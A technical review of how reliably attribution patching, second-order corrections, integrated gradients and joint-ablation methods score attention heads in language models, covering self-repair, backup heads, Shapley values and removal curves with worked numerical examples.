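Taking the gradient at a different point doesn't solve the problem. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) use the gradient halfway between the two states, though they study learned directions within a model's state rather than heads. For a purely quadratic function, this eliminates the second-order error. But in the sigmoid example, the midpoints are 0 for A and −5 for B, so the estimates swap and A gets 97%.

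### The heads that attribution patching misses

Kramár and colleagues found saturation in the Pythia language models when they patched a head's queries and keys, the vectors whose dot products are the attention scores. On a prompt about cities and countries, attribution patching ranked many queries and keys low even though patching them had large effects. Patching many of these also changed the attention weights a lot, as expected from saturation.

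Their fix calculates the softmax exactly with the patched query or key, and uses the gradient only for the computation after the attention weights. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes. The fix doesn't change the estimate for a head's output, because that output joins the residual stream after the head's own softmax. In the example above, the saturation is in later heads, so A's output would still score 0.066.

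The second kind of failure is cancellation. A head can affect the metric directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. If it understates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 0.19, so cancellation can inflate a score as well as shrink it.

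Kramár and colleagues introduced GradDrop to catch the heads that cancellation hides. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. If the indirect effect passes through one layer, blocking that layer reveals the direct effect of 1.0. The average is then 0.10 in a 12-layer model, which happens to be right, but it would be 0.03 in a 48-layer model. GradDrop is therefore better at detecting a missed head than at measuring its effect. It would also give a positive score to a head whose direct and indirect effects really do cancel.

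AtP* combines both fixes. Kramár and colleagues found that cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, so GradDrop helps less in averages over many prompts. They recommend only the softmax fix for scoring attention heads over a set of prompts.

Their evidence is about ranks. They use attribution patching to choose candidates and then measure those candidates exactly, so an inflated estimate wastes some computing time but is corrected by the exact measurement. They state that they have no evidence on how closely the estimated sizes match the true ones, and they didn't assess how common inflated estimates are. This is reasonable if the aim is to find important heads, but a top share depends on the sizes of the scores.

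### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, do measure the sizes. They compared estimates with exact patching in models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, using the log-probability of the correct token as the metric. They also propose a correction, which keeps the second-order term:

s ≈ −∇m(x) · δ − ½ δᵀHδ

The correction needs only the product Hδ, called a Hessian-vector product, and not the full matrix H, which would take far too much computation to build. A second backward pass can calculate Hδ by differentiating ∇m · δ. If the Hessian changes along the path from h(x) to h(x′) at a rate of at most L, the remaining error is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ.

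For large changes, splitting the path into K equal steps and reapplying the correction at each step lowers the error bound by a factor of K².

The second-order term also gives a warning sign, which they call the reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇m(x) · δ|)

This is the size of the missing term relative to the estimate. A value near 0 suggests the estimate is sound, and a value near 1 suggests the error could be as large as the estimate.

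The main alternative is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over points between h(x) and h(x′) instead of using the gradient at h(x) alone. The table shows the results of these methods on the sigmoid example. The five-step correction and the ten-step average each use ten backward passes per head, and both start from the clean output.

| Method | Head A | Head B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
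| Exact patching | 0.987 | 0.500 | 34% |
| Gradient at the start | 0.066 | 2.500 | 97% |
| Gradient at the midpoint | 2.500 | 0.066 | 3% |
| Second-order correction | 0.394 | 2.500 | 86% |
| Second-order correction, five steps | 0.994 | 0.551 | 36% |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 0.986 | 0.625 | 39% |

A single second-order step recovers less than half of A's effect. It leaves B's estimate unchanged because the sigmoid is steepest at u = 0, where its second derivative is zero. B's reliability score is therefore 0, the best possible, although its estimate is five times too large. A's score is 4.9, which clearly signals an unreliable estimate. The reliability score measures curvature only at the starting point, so it can fail to detect that a function flattens out later.

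The reliability score is a useful but imprecise filter. Zhang and Wang tested it on 3,600 estimates for heads and MLP neurons in Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the estimates, including 89% of those that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang report two measures of error. The median error over all heads was only 4% to 7% in the four models where they measured it, but most heads have little to do with any one task. They also averaged the absolute errors of the estimates for the five heads with the largest exact effects, then divided by the range of the exact scores. This top-five error ran from 7% to 69% across 14 combinations of model and task.

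The table shows eight of the 14. GIM, another gradient method, changes how the gradient passes through the softmax. A dash means that no result was reported.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, greater-than | 7.4% | 0.6% | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% | 24.8% |
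| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% | 54.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – | 30.6% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% | 41.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% | 77.7% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% | 75.1% |

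The median error across heads can be low even when the error on the leading heads is large. On factual-recall prompts, the median error over all heads in Pythia-410M was 4.1%, but the error on the five leading heads was 69% of the range.

The type of corruption may explain some of the differences between tasks. For the indirect object task, Zhang and Wang swapped names, and attribution patching's errors were between 15% and 22% in all five models. For factual recall, they replaced one token with a random one from the vocabulary, a much less controlled change, and the errors were between 42% and 69%.

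A faulty linear approximation cannot fully explain the factual-recall errors. Integrated gradients, applied to one head at a time, adds up the metric's slope along the whole path, so with enough steps it reproduces the exact effect. Ten steps should remove at least 90% of a purely second-order error. They came close to that on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, but lowered the error only from 69% to 64% on factual recall in Pythia-410M.

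On the indirect object task in Pythia-410M, integrated gradients didn't improve with more steps either. Its error was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35. Zhang and Wang attribute this model's errors to changes too large for a Taylor expansion. This explains why a single second-order step makes the error worse, but not why the error is still 18.5% with 35 gradients along the path. Some of the error probably has another source, such as a mismatch between the intervention the gradients approximate and the one the exact runs carried out. The top-five errors for factual recall therefore probably overstate the harm from linearisation, and the results for GPT-2 small, Qwen and Llama on the indirect object task are better evidence of it.

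The replacement value also affects the error of the gradient estimates. In Gemma-2-2B, the median error over heads was 7% with a random token in the prompt, 16% with resample ablation and 18% with zero ablation. In GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, it was 5% with resampling and 13% with zeros. Zeroing a head usually changes its output a lot, so the Taylor expansion predicts a larger error. Pythia-410M is an exception, with 13% for resampling and 9% for zeros.

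### Which heads change places

Zhang and Wang also compared how the two methods rank the heads, using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the fraction of pairs of heads that both methods put in the same order, minus the fraction that they put in opposite orders. The correlation ranged from 0.35 for Pythia-410M on the indirect object task to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on factual recall. If there were no ties, the methods put 68% and 86% of pairs in the same order, respectively.

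Much of the disorder must be among minor heads, because in both of these cases attribution patching had a perfect score on a measure of how well it recovered the top five. The second-order correction hardly changed the overall correlations, but it often moved heads into or out of a top-k list. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, the average overlap with the exact top five was 70% for attribution patching and 83% for the five-step correction. For the top 20, it was only 49% and 54%.

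The clearest single case is head L4H11 (layer 4, head 11) of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. Exact patching gave it an effect of 0.765 and ranked it 7th of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a researcher who kept only the top 20 heads would have missed it. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, and the head's reliability score of 1.32 would have flagged it in advance.

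The second-order term accounts for 0.230 of the missing 0.591, so most of this head's error comes from terms above second order, as with head A in the sigmoid example. This case therefore supports the warning more than the correction.

The ranks may also depend on how the researchers combined scores across prompts. In another test of the same model and task, Zhang and Wang averaged absolute scores over prompts, and attribution patching recovered all of the top ten heads. That could not happen if it put the 7th-ranked head in 27th place, so the two tests must differ in their prompts or averaging.

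### Whether the error is local

Zhang and Wang argue that the error comes mainly from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, whereas earlier fixes correct for curvature at the patched component. To test this, they compared the second derivative of an MLP neuron's activation function (local curvature) with the second derivative of the final metric with respect to the neuron's input (network curvature). The network curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the correlation between them was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the local curvature produced errors above 750%, which is worse than no correction.

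For neurons, this is strong evidence against a local second-order correction. It is less relevant to AtP* and attention heads. The softmax fix in AtP* calculates a non-linear step exactly, so it doesn't use local curvature to estimate effects in the rest of the network. GradDrop deals with later layers, where Zhang and Wang locate the problem.

Their direct comparison has a similar weakness. On attention heads in Pythia-410M, the median error was 4.4% for attribution patching, 2.9% for AtP*, 2.6% for GIM and 1.0% for the second-order correction. But they wrote their own version of AtP*, and they describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, whereas the original GradDrop blocks gradients through one layer at a time. They also patched head outputs, and the softmax fix in the original AtP* doesn't change the estimates for those. The 2.9% may therefore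 not be a fair measure of AtP*, although the 1.0% is good evidence for their second-order correction.

GIM's accuracy depends heavily on which heads are included. Its median error over all heads in Pythia-410M was lower than attribution patching's, but its top-five error was higher on 12 of 13 model-task pairs. Zhang and Wang point out that GIM's designers aimed to find circuits of edges, not to score single heads. The top-five error is more relevant for measuring concentration, because an estimator can score a hundred minor heads more accurately and still get the top share badly wrong if its estimate for the leading head is off.

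### Integrated gradients, relevance patching and learned masks

Integrated gradients comes in two versions that measure different things. The version in the tables above moves one head's output along its path and keeps everything else clean. It needs a backward pass for each step and each head, so running ten steps on the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that a single task would take about 25 days on one GPU.

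The version that needs less compute moves all components, or the model's input, from clean to corrupted together, so each backward pass covers every head. But a head's score then includes its interactions with the others, and adding steps will not make it equal the exact effect of patching that head alone.

Suppose that either of two heads is enough to produce the behaviour. Write a and b for their outputs, each 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and let the metric be

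m = a + b − ab

Patching either head alone leaves m at 1, so both exact scores are zero. As both outputs fall together, the gradient for each head rises from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5, so this version of integrated gradients gives each head a score of 0.5. If a third head has an independent effect of 0.5, its share is 100% under exact patching and 33% under integrated gradients. Both shares are correct for what they measure, since exact patching includes only the effect of each head alone and integrated gradients also includes their joint effects.

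The fast version of the second-order correction appears to have the same property. Zhang and Wang say they calculate Hδ for all components at once and then read off each component's part. That part includes the component's interactions with everything else that changed. In the two-head example, the fast version gives each head 0.5 instead of zero. Their error bound applies to correcting one head at a time, so it may not hold when the batched calculation is used to get isolated scores.

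Relevance patching keeps the change in the head's output but replaces the ordinary gradient with one that uses modified rules for passing credit back through the network's non-linear operations. These rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining image classifiers. Zhang and Wang left relevance patching out of their tests because it works at a different level of detail, so its errors on single heads can't be compared with those in the table.

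*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) tested a method related to relevance patching, along with many others. Its own method learns scores instead of computing them from a formula. At each training step, it picks a random number k, keeps roughly the top k components under the current scores, and blends the rest towards their values on the corrupted prompt. It then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original behaviour. After training, the scores give an order in which to add components to a circuit.

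They compared the resulting rankings with those of other methods on tasks including the indirect object task, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. One of the weaker methods was input-times-gradient, which has the same formula as attribution patching. The weaker gradient methods disagreed clearly with the learned ranking on MLP blocks, but not on attention heads. Exact patching, relevance propagation and other learned masks agreed more closely with the learned ranking.

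This supports using gradients to rank heads, but less so when scoring heads and MLP blocks in one list, because errors on the MLP blocks change the total and therefore every head's share. Two estimators can also agree on a ranking but give scores of very different sizes, and the circuits built from them can still overlap weakly.

The learned scores can't measure concentration. Arora and colleagues note that adding the same constant to every score leaves the ordering, and everything the method does with it, unchanged. With scores of 3, 1, 1 and 1, the highest score is 50% of the total. Adding 10 to each score lowers that share to 28%, even though both sets of scores describe the same result.

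They do report compactness, which scores a method higher for finding small sets of components that preserve the model's answers. Their method either beat integrated gradients on compactness or came close, depending on the type of component. Like Li and Janson's circuit tests, compactness doesn't show how much of the total score comes from a few heads.

Arora and colleagues also cite a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as a reason not to rely on formulas such as integrated gradients. It shows that, in the worst case, methods whose scores add up to the total change and which treat sums of functions linearly do no better than guessing at how a model responds to local changes. Integrated gradients had low errors on several of the tasks above, so this needn't happen in practice.

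### Single heads and whole residual streams

Attribution patching is best supported for small components. Nanda speculated that it would work worse for whole layers or residual streams, because patching them makes a larger change. Zhang and Wang's median errors fit this prediction well.

| Component | Median error of attribution patching |
|---|---|
| Attention head outputs | 4–7% |
| MLP neurons, after the activation function | 4–6% |
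| MLP neurons, before the activation function | 33–35% |
| Whole MLP layer outputs (one model) | 46% |
| Whole residual stream | 42–45% |

The error depends on where the patch is applied as well as on size. It is large even for a single neuron if the patch comes before the activation function, because the patch then passes through one more non-linear step.

For the residual stream, part of the problem is layer normalisation, which rescales the stream to a fixed length before each block. Kramár and colleagues analyse a simple version that divides a vector by its length. If patching replaces a stream of (1, 0) with (0, 1), the normalised vector is also (0, 1), but the linear approximation gives (1, 1). The error is 71% of the true change. If a head instead adds only (0, 0.05) to the original stream, the error is about 2.5% of the change.

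As noted earlier, errors for leading heads can be much larger than these medians. Errors may also vary by layer. In GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang found that the curvature changed fastest along the patching path in the first layer and slowest in the last, and they conclude that the last few layers hardly need the correction. Estimates for late heads, such as the name movers, should therefore be more trustworthy than those for the earlier heads that feed them. Gemma-2-2B showed no such trend.

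### Whether the errors concentrate credit

The errors reorder some heads, but it is unknown whether they usually make scores look more concentrated or less. Zhang and Wang don't report a top share for either the estimates or the exact scores. Their top-five errors are absolute values, so they don't show whether attribution patching overestimated or underestimated the leading heads' scores.

The direction of the error makes a large difference. Suppose the five leading heads each have an exact effect of 10, the range is also 10, and all the other heads add up to 50, so the top five hold 50% of the total. With an average error of 69%, each of the five could be estimated at 3.1, which lowers their share to 24%, or at 16.9, which raises it to 63%.

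Zhang and Wang say that when they swap the names, attribution patching tends to underestimate heads whose outputs change a lot, and they present L4H11 as typical. If those heads also have the largest effects, the estimates would understate concentration. But Zhang and Wang don't tabulate this pattern, and L4H11 ranked only seventh, so underestimating it raises the top head's share.

Its effect on that share is small, however, even with a drop of twenty places. Seven heads had exact effects of at least 0.765, so the exact total was at least 5.36. If all the other estimates were right, lowering L4H11's score by 0.591 would raise every other head's share by at most 12% in relative terms, for example from 30% to 34%.

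Kramár and colleagues plot the distribution of exact effects for several models and prompts, but they don't show the distribution of the estimates beside it. Their exact score averages over prompts before taking the absolute value, while their estimate takes absolute values first, as Michel and colleagues' gradient score does. Some of the difference between the two distributions would therefore come from the order of these steps, even if every gradient estimate were exact.

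To estimate the top head's share reliably, a researcher can measure the leading candidates exactly and put a limit on the rest. Kramár and colleagues provide a diagnostic for setting that limit. It patches random subsets of the components to calculate, at a chosen confidence level, the largest effect that any unchecked component could have. Suppose exact patching of 20 heads in GPT-2 small gives a total effect of 5, including 2 from the leading head, and the diagnostic limits each of the other 124 heads to 0.02. The total for all heads then lies between 5 and 7.48, and the leading head's share lies between 27% and 40%.

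## Removing several heads together

An exact intervention measures the effect of changing one head while all the others stay as they are. When heads can substitute for each other or depend on each other, the single-head scores don't add up to the effect of removing the group. A minor head can receive nearly all the credit even when every measurement is free of error.

### Two heads and a truth table

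Suppose heads A and B can each be clean or corrupted, and the metric is 1 if the model does the task and 0 if it fails.

| Head A | Head B | Metric if either head is enough | Metric if both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | Corrupted | 0 | 0 |
| Clean | Corrupted | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted | Clean | 1 | 0 |
| Clean | Clean | 1 | 1 |

Noising starts from the last row and corrupts one head, while denoising starts from the first row and restores one, so the two can give opposite scores.

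A third head, C, contributes 0.2 to the metric whatever the other two do. The last row of the table uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit.

| | A | B | C | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of A and B is enough, noising | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 100% |
| Either of A and B is enough, denoising | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 9% |
| Both A and B are needed, noising | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 9% |
| Both A and B are needed, denoising | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 100% |
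| Shapley values, in both cases | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 17% |

C is the least important of the three heads, but it receives the whole attribution score if the researcher patches in the wrong direction. Patching in both directions reveals the problem, because a head that scores zero under noising and high under denoising probably belongs to a redundant group. Similarly, Li and colleagues score sets of heads by both removal and recovery, because removing heads may lower the metric just by disrupting the model, and patching may change the answer even if other heads would have preserved the behaviour.

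With three heads, testing in both directions can still miss heads that matter. If the task needs any two of the three, corrupting one leaves two working, so the output doesn't change. Restoring one when all three are corrupted leaves only one working, so the output doesn't change then either. All three heads score zero in both directions, although the task depends entirely on them.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

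To calculate Shapley values, start with every head corrupted and restore the heads one at a time in a random order. Each head gets credit for the change in the metric when its turn comes, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For n heads,

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every group S that doesn't include head i, |S| is the number of heads in the group, and v(S) is the metric when only the heads in S are clean. Two heads have only two possible orders, so each head's value is the average of its noising and denoising scores. In the example where any two of three heads are enough, a head gets credit only if it comes second, so each gets a third.

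Shapley values always add up to the difference between the clean and corrupted runs, which single-head scores need not do. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, split the effect of removing a group into parts that show where the difference comes from. For two heads,

effect of removing both = effect of A + effect of B + interaction

The effect of removing heads A and B together is the effect of removing A alone, plus the effect of removing B alone, plus an interaction term. Suppose the joint effect is 1. If either head is enough for the behavior, the sum is 0 + 0 + 1. If both are needed, it is 1 + 1 − 1. The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the heads involved, so A's score is 0 + ½ = ½ in the first case and 1 − ½ = ½ in the second.

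Both calculations give 0.5, so the Shapley value alone can't show whether two heads are redundant or depend on each other. Computing it exactly would also take too much compute, because GPT-2 small's 144 heads form about 2 × 10⁴³ groups. Researchers would have to sample random orders instead, which adds noise to the scores. And on average, half of the heads are corrupted when a head's turn comes, which is far from how the model normally operates.

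### How much later components make up

Self-repair makes trained models behave like the redundant case, because later components respond when a researcher removes a head. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by comparing two changes:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

The direct effect is what the head's output adds to the correct token's logit, excluding anything later components do with that output. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

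The best-documented example is the indirect object circuit, where Wang and colleagues found eight backup heads that take over when the three name movers are missing. Gong and colleagues found that removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by another 0.57. The total loss was therefore about 0.85 without the backups' response and 0.28 with it, so the response offset about two-thirds of the loss.

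Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. This is hard to predict from single-head scores. Gong and colleagues calculated the chance that a randomly chosen backup outscores a randomly chosen head from the rest of the model, which would be 50% if the scores were random. It was 60% for single ablation, 65% for attribution patching and 67% for the best of the other methods that examine only the intact model. It was 94% when they scored each head by how much its effect grew after they removed the name movers. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, it was 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to damage in general.

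Their method is less reliable outside this circuit. The rank correlation between its scores and the measured repair was positive in 11 of 12 tests covering four kinds of head, but it averaged only 0.12.

McGrath and colleagues found a similar effect in 2023 in Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model. When they removed a whole layer, later layers compensated. They named this the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda suspected that removing a whole layer was too drastic and that removing single heads would give cleaner results. They used resample ablation to test individual heads on ordinary text in seven models, up to the size of Llama-7B. To reduce noise, they averaged over the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect.

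Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and no simpler than self-repair for layers. The amount varied between heads and, for the same head, between tokens. On some tokens the repair exceeded the original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

Rushing and Nanda think circuit research can tolerate incomplete repair. They argue that the importance of components is "extremely heavy-tailed", so even a large reduction in the leading heads' scores won't change which heads are important. This argument is reasonable for finding the leading heads, but it relies on the heavy tail being real, so it can't be used as evidence for the tail. It also doesn't apply to a backup head, whose score may be close to zero until the main heads are removed.

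Self-repair can raise or lower the leading head's share of the total score. Suppose five heads have direct effects of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so the leading head has 50% of the total. If later components compensate for three-quarters of the leading head's effect and none of the others', all five heads score 1 and the leading head's share falls to 20%. If they instead compensate fully for the four smaller effects and not at all for the largest, its share rises to 100%.

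### The part played by normalisation

Some self-repair needs no other head or MLP block to respond. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length, which is S in the intact model and S′ after the ablation. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so S′ is smaller than S and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head in the last layer, with nothing else after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

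change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's direct effect.

In one Pythia-160M head that shows the effect clearly, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of tested tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda found that normalisation could make up around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the figure as up to around 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

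The 30% is also rough. Rushing and Nanda calculated the fraction for each token and clipped it to 0–100% because some values were extreme. Clipping sets every negative value to zero, so values scattered evenly around zero would still have a positive average. They treat the figure as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement.

Normalisation matters less for the backup heads in the indirect object circuit. Gong and colleagues repeated their test with the divisors fixed at their original values, and the backups kept about 80% of the growth in their effect. The apparent responses of other heads shrank more, so the backups became easier to pick out.

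### Backups and counterweights

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that apparent backups are usually counterweights, components that already counteract a signal in the intact model. Suppose head A adds 1 to the metric, and head N reads A's output and subtracts 0.7 of whatever A added. Removing A lowers the metric from 0.3 to zero, because N then has nothing to subtract. Removing N raises the metric by 0.7. N therefore has 70% of the absolute total, more than the head it suppresses. If the two heads were redundant instead, both would score zero.

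To test this, Ahmad and colleagues gradually changed the signal in one or two neurons that help four language models judge statements as true or false. A dose of +1 is the normal signal, 0 is neutral and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. They measured how much other components contributed to the answer at each dose. A backup that switches on should stay level and then rise, but for most components the contribution followed a straight line:

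contribution = own + γ · dose

Of the 81 components that these neurons could affect, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In the indirect object circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed a straight line, all with negative slopes.

This is good evidence of a gradual response, but a negative slope doesn't mean that a component normally works against the behaviour. A head with own = 0.8 and γ = −0.3 contributes 0.5 in the intact model and 0.8 when the signal is neutral. It helps in both cases, and more when the main head is missing, so it fits the usual idea of a backup. The backups that Gong and colleagues measured look like this, since their direct contribution was already +0.57 before anything was removed.

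The two processes can also occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment that removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. As more heads were removed, the backup response grew, while heads that suppress copying lost nearly all of their effect.

Ahmad and colleagues also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in their true-or-false task. This is consistent with Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30%, because removing a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, while reversing a signal doesn't necessarily do so.

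### Four heads that matter more together

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, reports the effects of removing heads singly and jointly in a small model. The model has 51 million parameters and 128 heads, and was trained on children's stories mixed with a memory task, in which it must recall a secret code given earlier in the text. Xu chose four heads in the first layer because their outputs began to vary with the content of the prompt as the model learned the task. The table shows accuracy on the memory task after setting heads to zero.

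| Heads removed | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | – |
| Head 3 | 0.831 | 0.012 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 | 0.036 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 | 0.071 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 | 0.247 |
| *Sum of the four single losses* | | *0.366* |
| All four | 0.151 | 0.692 |
| All 16 heads in the layer | 0.129 | 0.714 |

When heads are removed one at a time, head 15 accounts for 67% of the summed loss, and the effective number of heads is 2.0. But removing all four together causes a loss almost twice that sum, and head 15's single loss is only 36% of the joint loss. The single scores can't assign the excess to any head, because it appears only when several heads are missing.

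Some of the excess could come from using accuracy as the metric, since removing one head can have little effect on accuracy when it is high. As a rough correction, the losses can be measured in log-odds, which gives 0.09, 0.25, 0.46 and 1.29 for the four heads removed individually. If these losses added up, removing all four heads would leave an accuracy of about 0.40, but it actually left 0.15. The shape of the accuracy scale therefore explains only about a quarter of the excess, and redundancy probably explains much of the rest.

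The attention patterns also suggest that all four heads contribute to recalling the code. When the model has to give the code, head 3 directs 15% of its attention to the place where the text first stated it, head 6 directs 14%, head 14 directs 23% and head 15 directs 27%. Head 15 accounts for 34% of the four heads' total, half its share of the losses measured by removing each head alone.

Shapley values would divide the whole 0.692 among the heads, but they require the accuracy after removing each pair and each set of three, which the table lacks. If removing more heads never raises accuracy, the available results only limit head 15's share to between 16% and 78%. Ten more runs of this small model would provide the missing accuracies and determine the exact share. They would also test Xu's claim that the full effect requires removing all four heads, since removing heads 14 and 15 alone might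 do nearly as much damage.

The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because a figure caption in the same paper gives different accuracies for the same stage of training, about 0.96 before the joint removal and 0.20 after. Removing the heads together causes a large loss of accuracy either way, but the losses from removing single heads can't be compared with this second baseline.

### Six leading heads with a small joint effect

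Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) found the opposite pattern in a DeBERTa model that detects prompt injection, which is text meant to make a language model ignore its instructions. They score a head by multiplying three numbers:

influence = push towards one answer × share of its layer × share of the layer in the network

When Bouger and colleagues removed the six leading heads for correctly detected attacks, F1, which combines precision and recall, fell by only 0.014, to 0.898. The model missed 257 more attacks out of roughly 10,000 and correctly cleared 50 more harmless prompts. They also chose six heads by each of the first two factors alone, and repeated all three choices for correctly cleared harmless prompts. Across the six tests, F1 fell by between 0.007 and 0.015. These losses were small even though the scores had looked concentrated. On harmless prompts that the model wrongly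 flagged as attacks, for example, the leading head's average score was 0.13 and the next two were 0.01 each.

They suggest that other heads compensate, but leave this for future work. The score could also be responsible, since multiplying the factors exaggerates differences between heads. If one head scores twice as high as each of three others on every factor, its share is 40% on any single factor and 73% on the product. The score also doesn't measure the effect of an intervention, so it may rank heads highly even if removing them would barely change the model's output.

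F1, like accuracy, changes only when answers do, so it could also hide part of the effect. Measuring the change in logits when the six heads are removed one at a time and then together would help to separate these explanations. A joint effect far above the sum of the single effects would suggest redundancy among the six. If the joint and single effects were all small, either heads outside the six compensate or the score overstated their importance. The ablation table also has no comparison with randomly chosen heads, so even the loss of 0.014 might not be specific to the leading heads.

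### Cumulative removal curves

A cumulative removal curve extends joint removal to the whole ranking. The researcher removes the highest-scoring head, then the top two, then the top three, and so on, and plots performance against the number of heads removed. Two more curves, one removing heads in random order and one starting from the bottom of the ranking, help interpret the result.

The table shows how five imaginary models, each with ten heads, perform after half their heads are removed. The ranking comes from single-head ablation. Where all scores are tied, the order is random and the table gives the average performance.

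| How the heads work | Single-head scores | Top five removed | Random five removed | Bottom five removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head does everything | One scores 100%, nine score 0 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Ten heads contribute equally | All score 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All ten are needed | All score 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Any one of the ten is enough | All score 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One head and one backup | All score 0 | 78% | 78% | 78% |

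The gap between the top-first and bottom-first curves is more informative than a steep fall in performance. A large gap means the heads differ in importance and the ranking has found some of the important ones. A steep fall alone doesn't show that a few heads matter most, because performance also collapses when all ten are needed.

The absence of a gap is harder to interpret. The last model is nearly as concentrated as the first, because only two of its ten heads matter, but those two can't be identified from single-head scores. If the researcher rescores the remaining heads after each removal, the second of the two gets a high score as soon as the first is gone. A curve based on fixed scores can therefore look flat even when removing the heads in a different order would lower performance almost immediately.

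Removing the lowest-scoring heads first can also make redundancy look like concentrated importance. When Michel and colleagues pruned heads in this order, performance fell sharply at the end. This could happen because a few top-ranked heads are important, or because many heads are interchangeable and too few were left.

Averaging the random-removal runs hides a similar difference. In the first model, the average curve passes through 50% after five removals, as if each head contributed a little. But in each run, performance is 100% until the important head is removed and 0% afterwards. Plotting the individual runs would show this.

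Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used removal curves to compare two explanations of how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. One is that models rely on induction heads, and the other is that they rely on function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. In 12 models, the researchers ranked the heads for each role and removed the top 1% to 20%. Removing either kind hurt accuracy more than removing random heads did, and the two curves converged as they removed more heads.

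The rankings of induction heads and function vector heads are correlated, so the longer lists overlapped more. Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test, but left the top 2% of function vector heads in place when removing induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as much damage as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still did much more. A steep curve for one ranking can therefore come from heads it shares with another.

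Even the revised curves can't show whether one head dominates. Pythia 6.9B has 1,024 heads, so removing the top 1% already takes out ten. A model that depends on one of those ten could have the same curve as a model that depends on all of them equally.

A flat section may also mean only that the metric is already near its minimum. Xu removed every head whose attention matched the induction pattern above a threshold, then lowered the threshold in steps to include more heads. In OLMo 1B, accuracy fell from 1.00% to 0.05% with two heads removed, and lowering the threshold further had almost no effect. In Pythia 1B, it fell from 4.05% to 0.25% with three heads removed, 0.05% with six and zero with eleven. Xu concludes that OLMo 1B uses two sharply specialized heads, while Pythia 1B spreads the work over more heads.

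OLMo 1B got only 20 of the 2,000 test sequences right to begin with, and one after two heads were removed. This is evidence that those two heads matter, but it can't show that the others contribute nothing, because removing them could reduce the score by at most one more correct answer. The logit of the right token could have kept falling after accuracy reached its floor.

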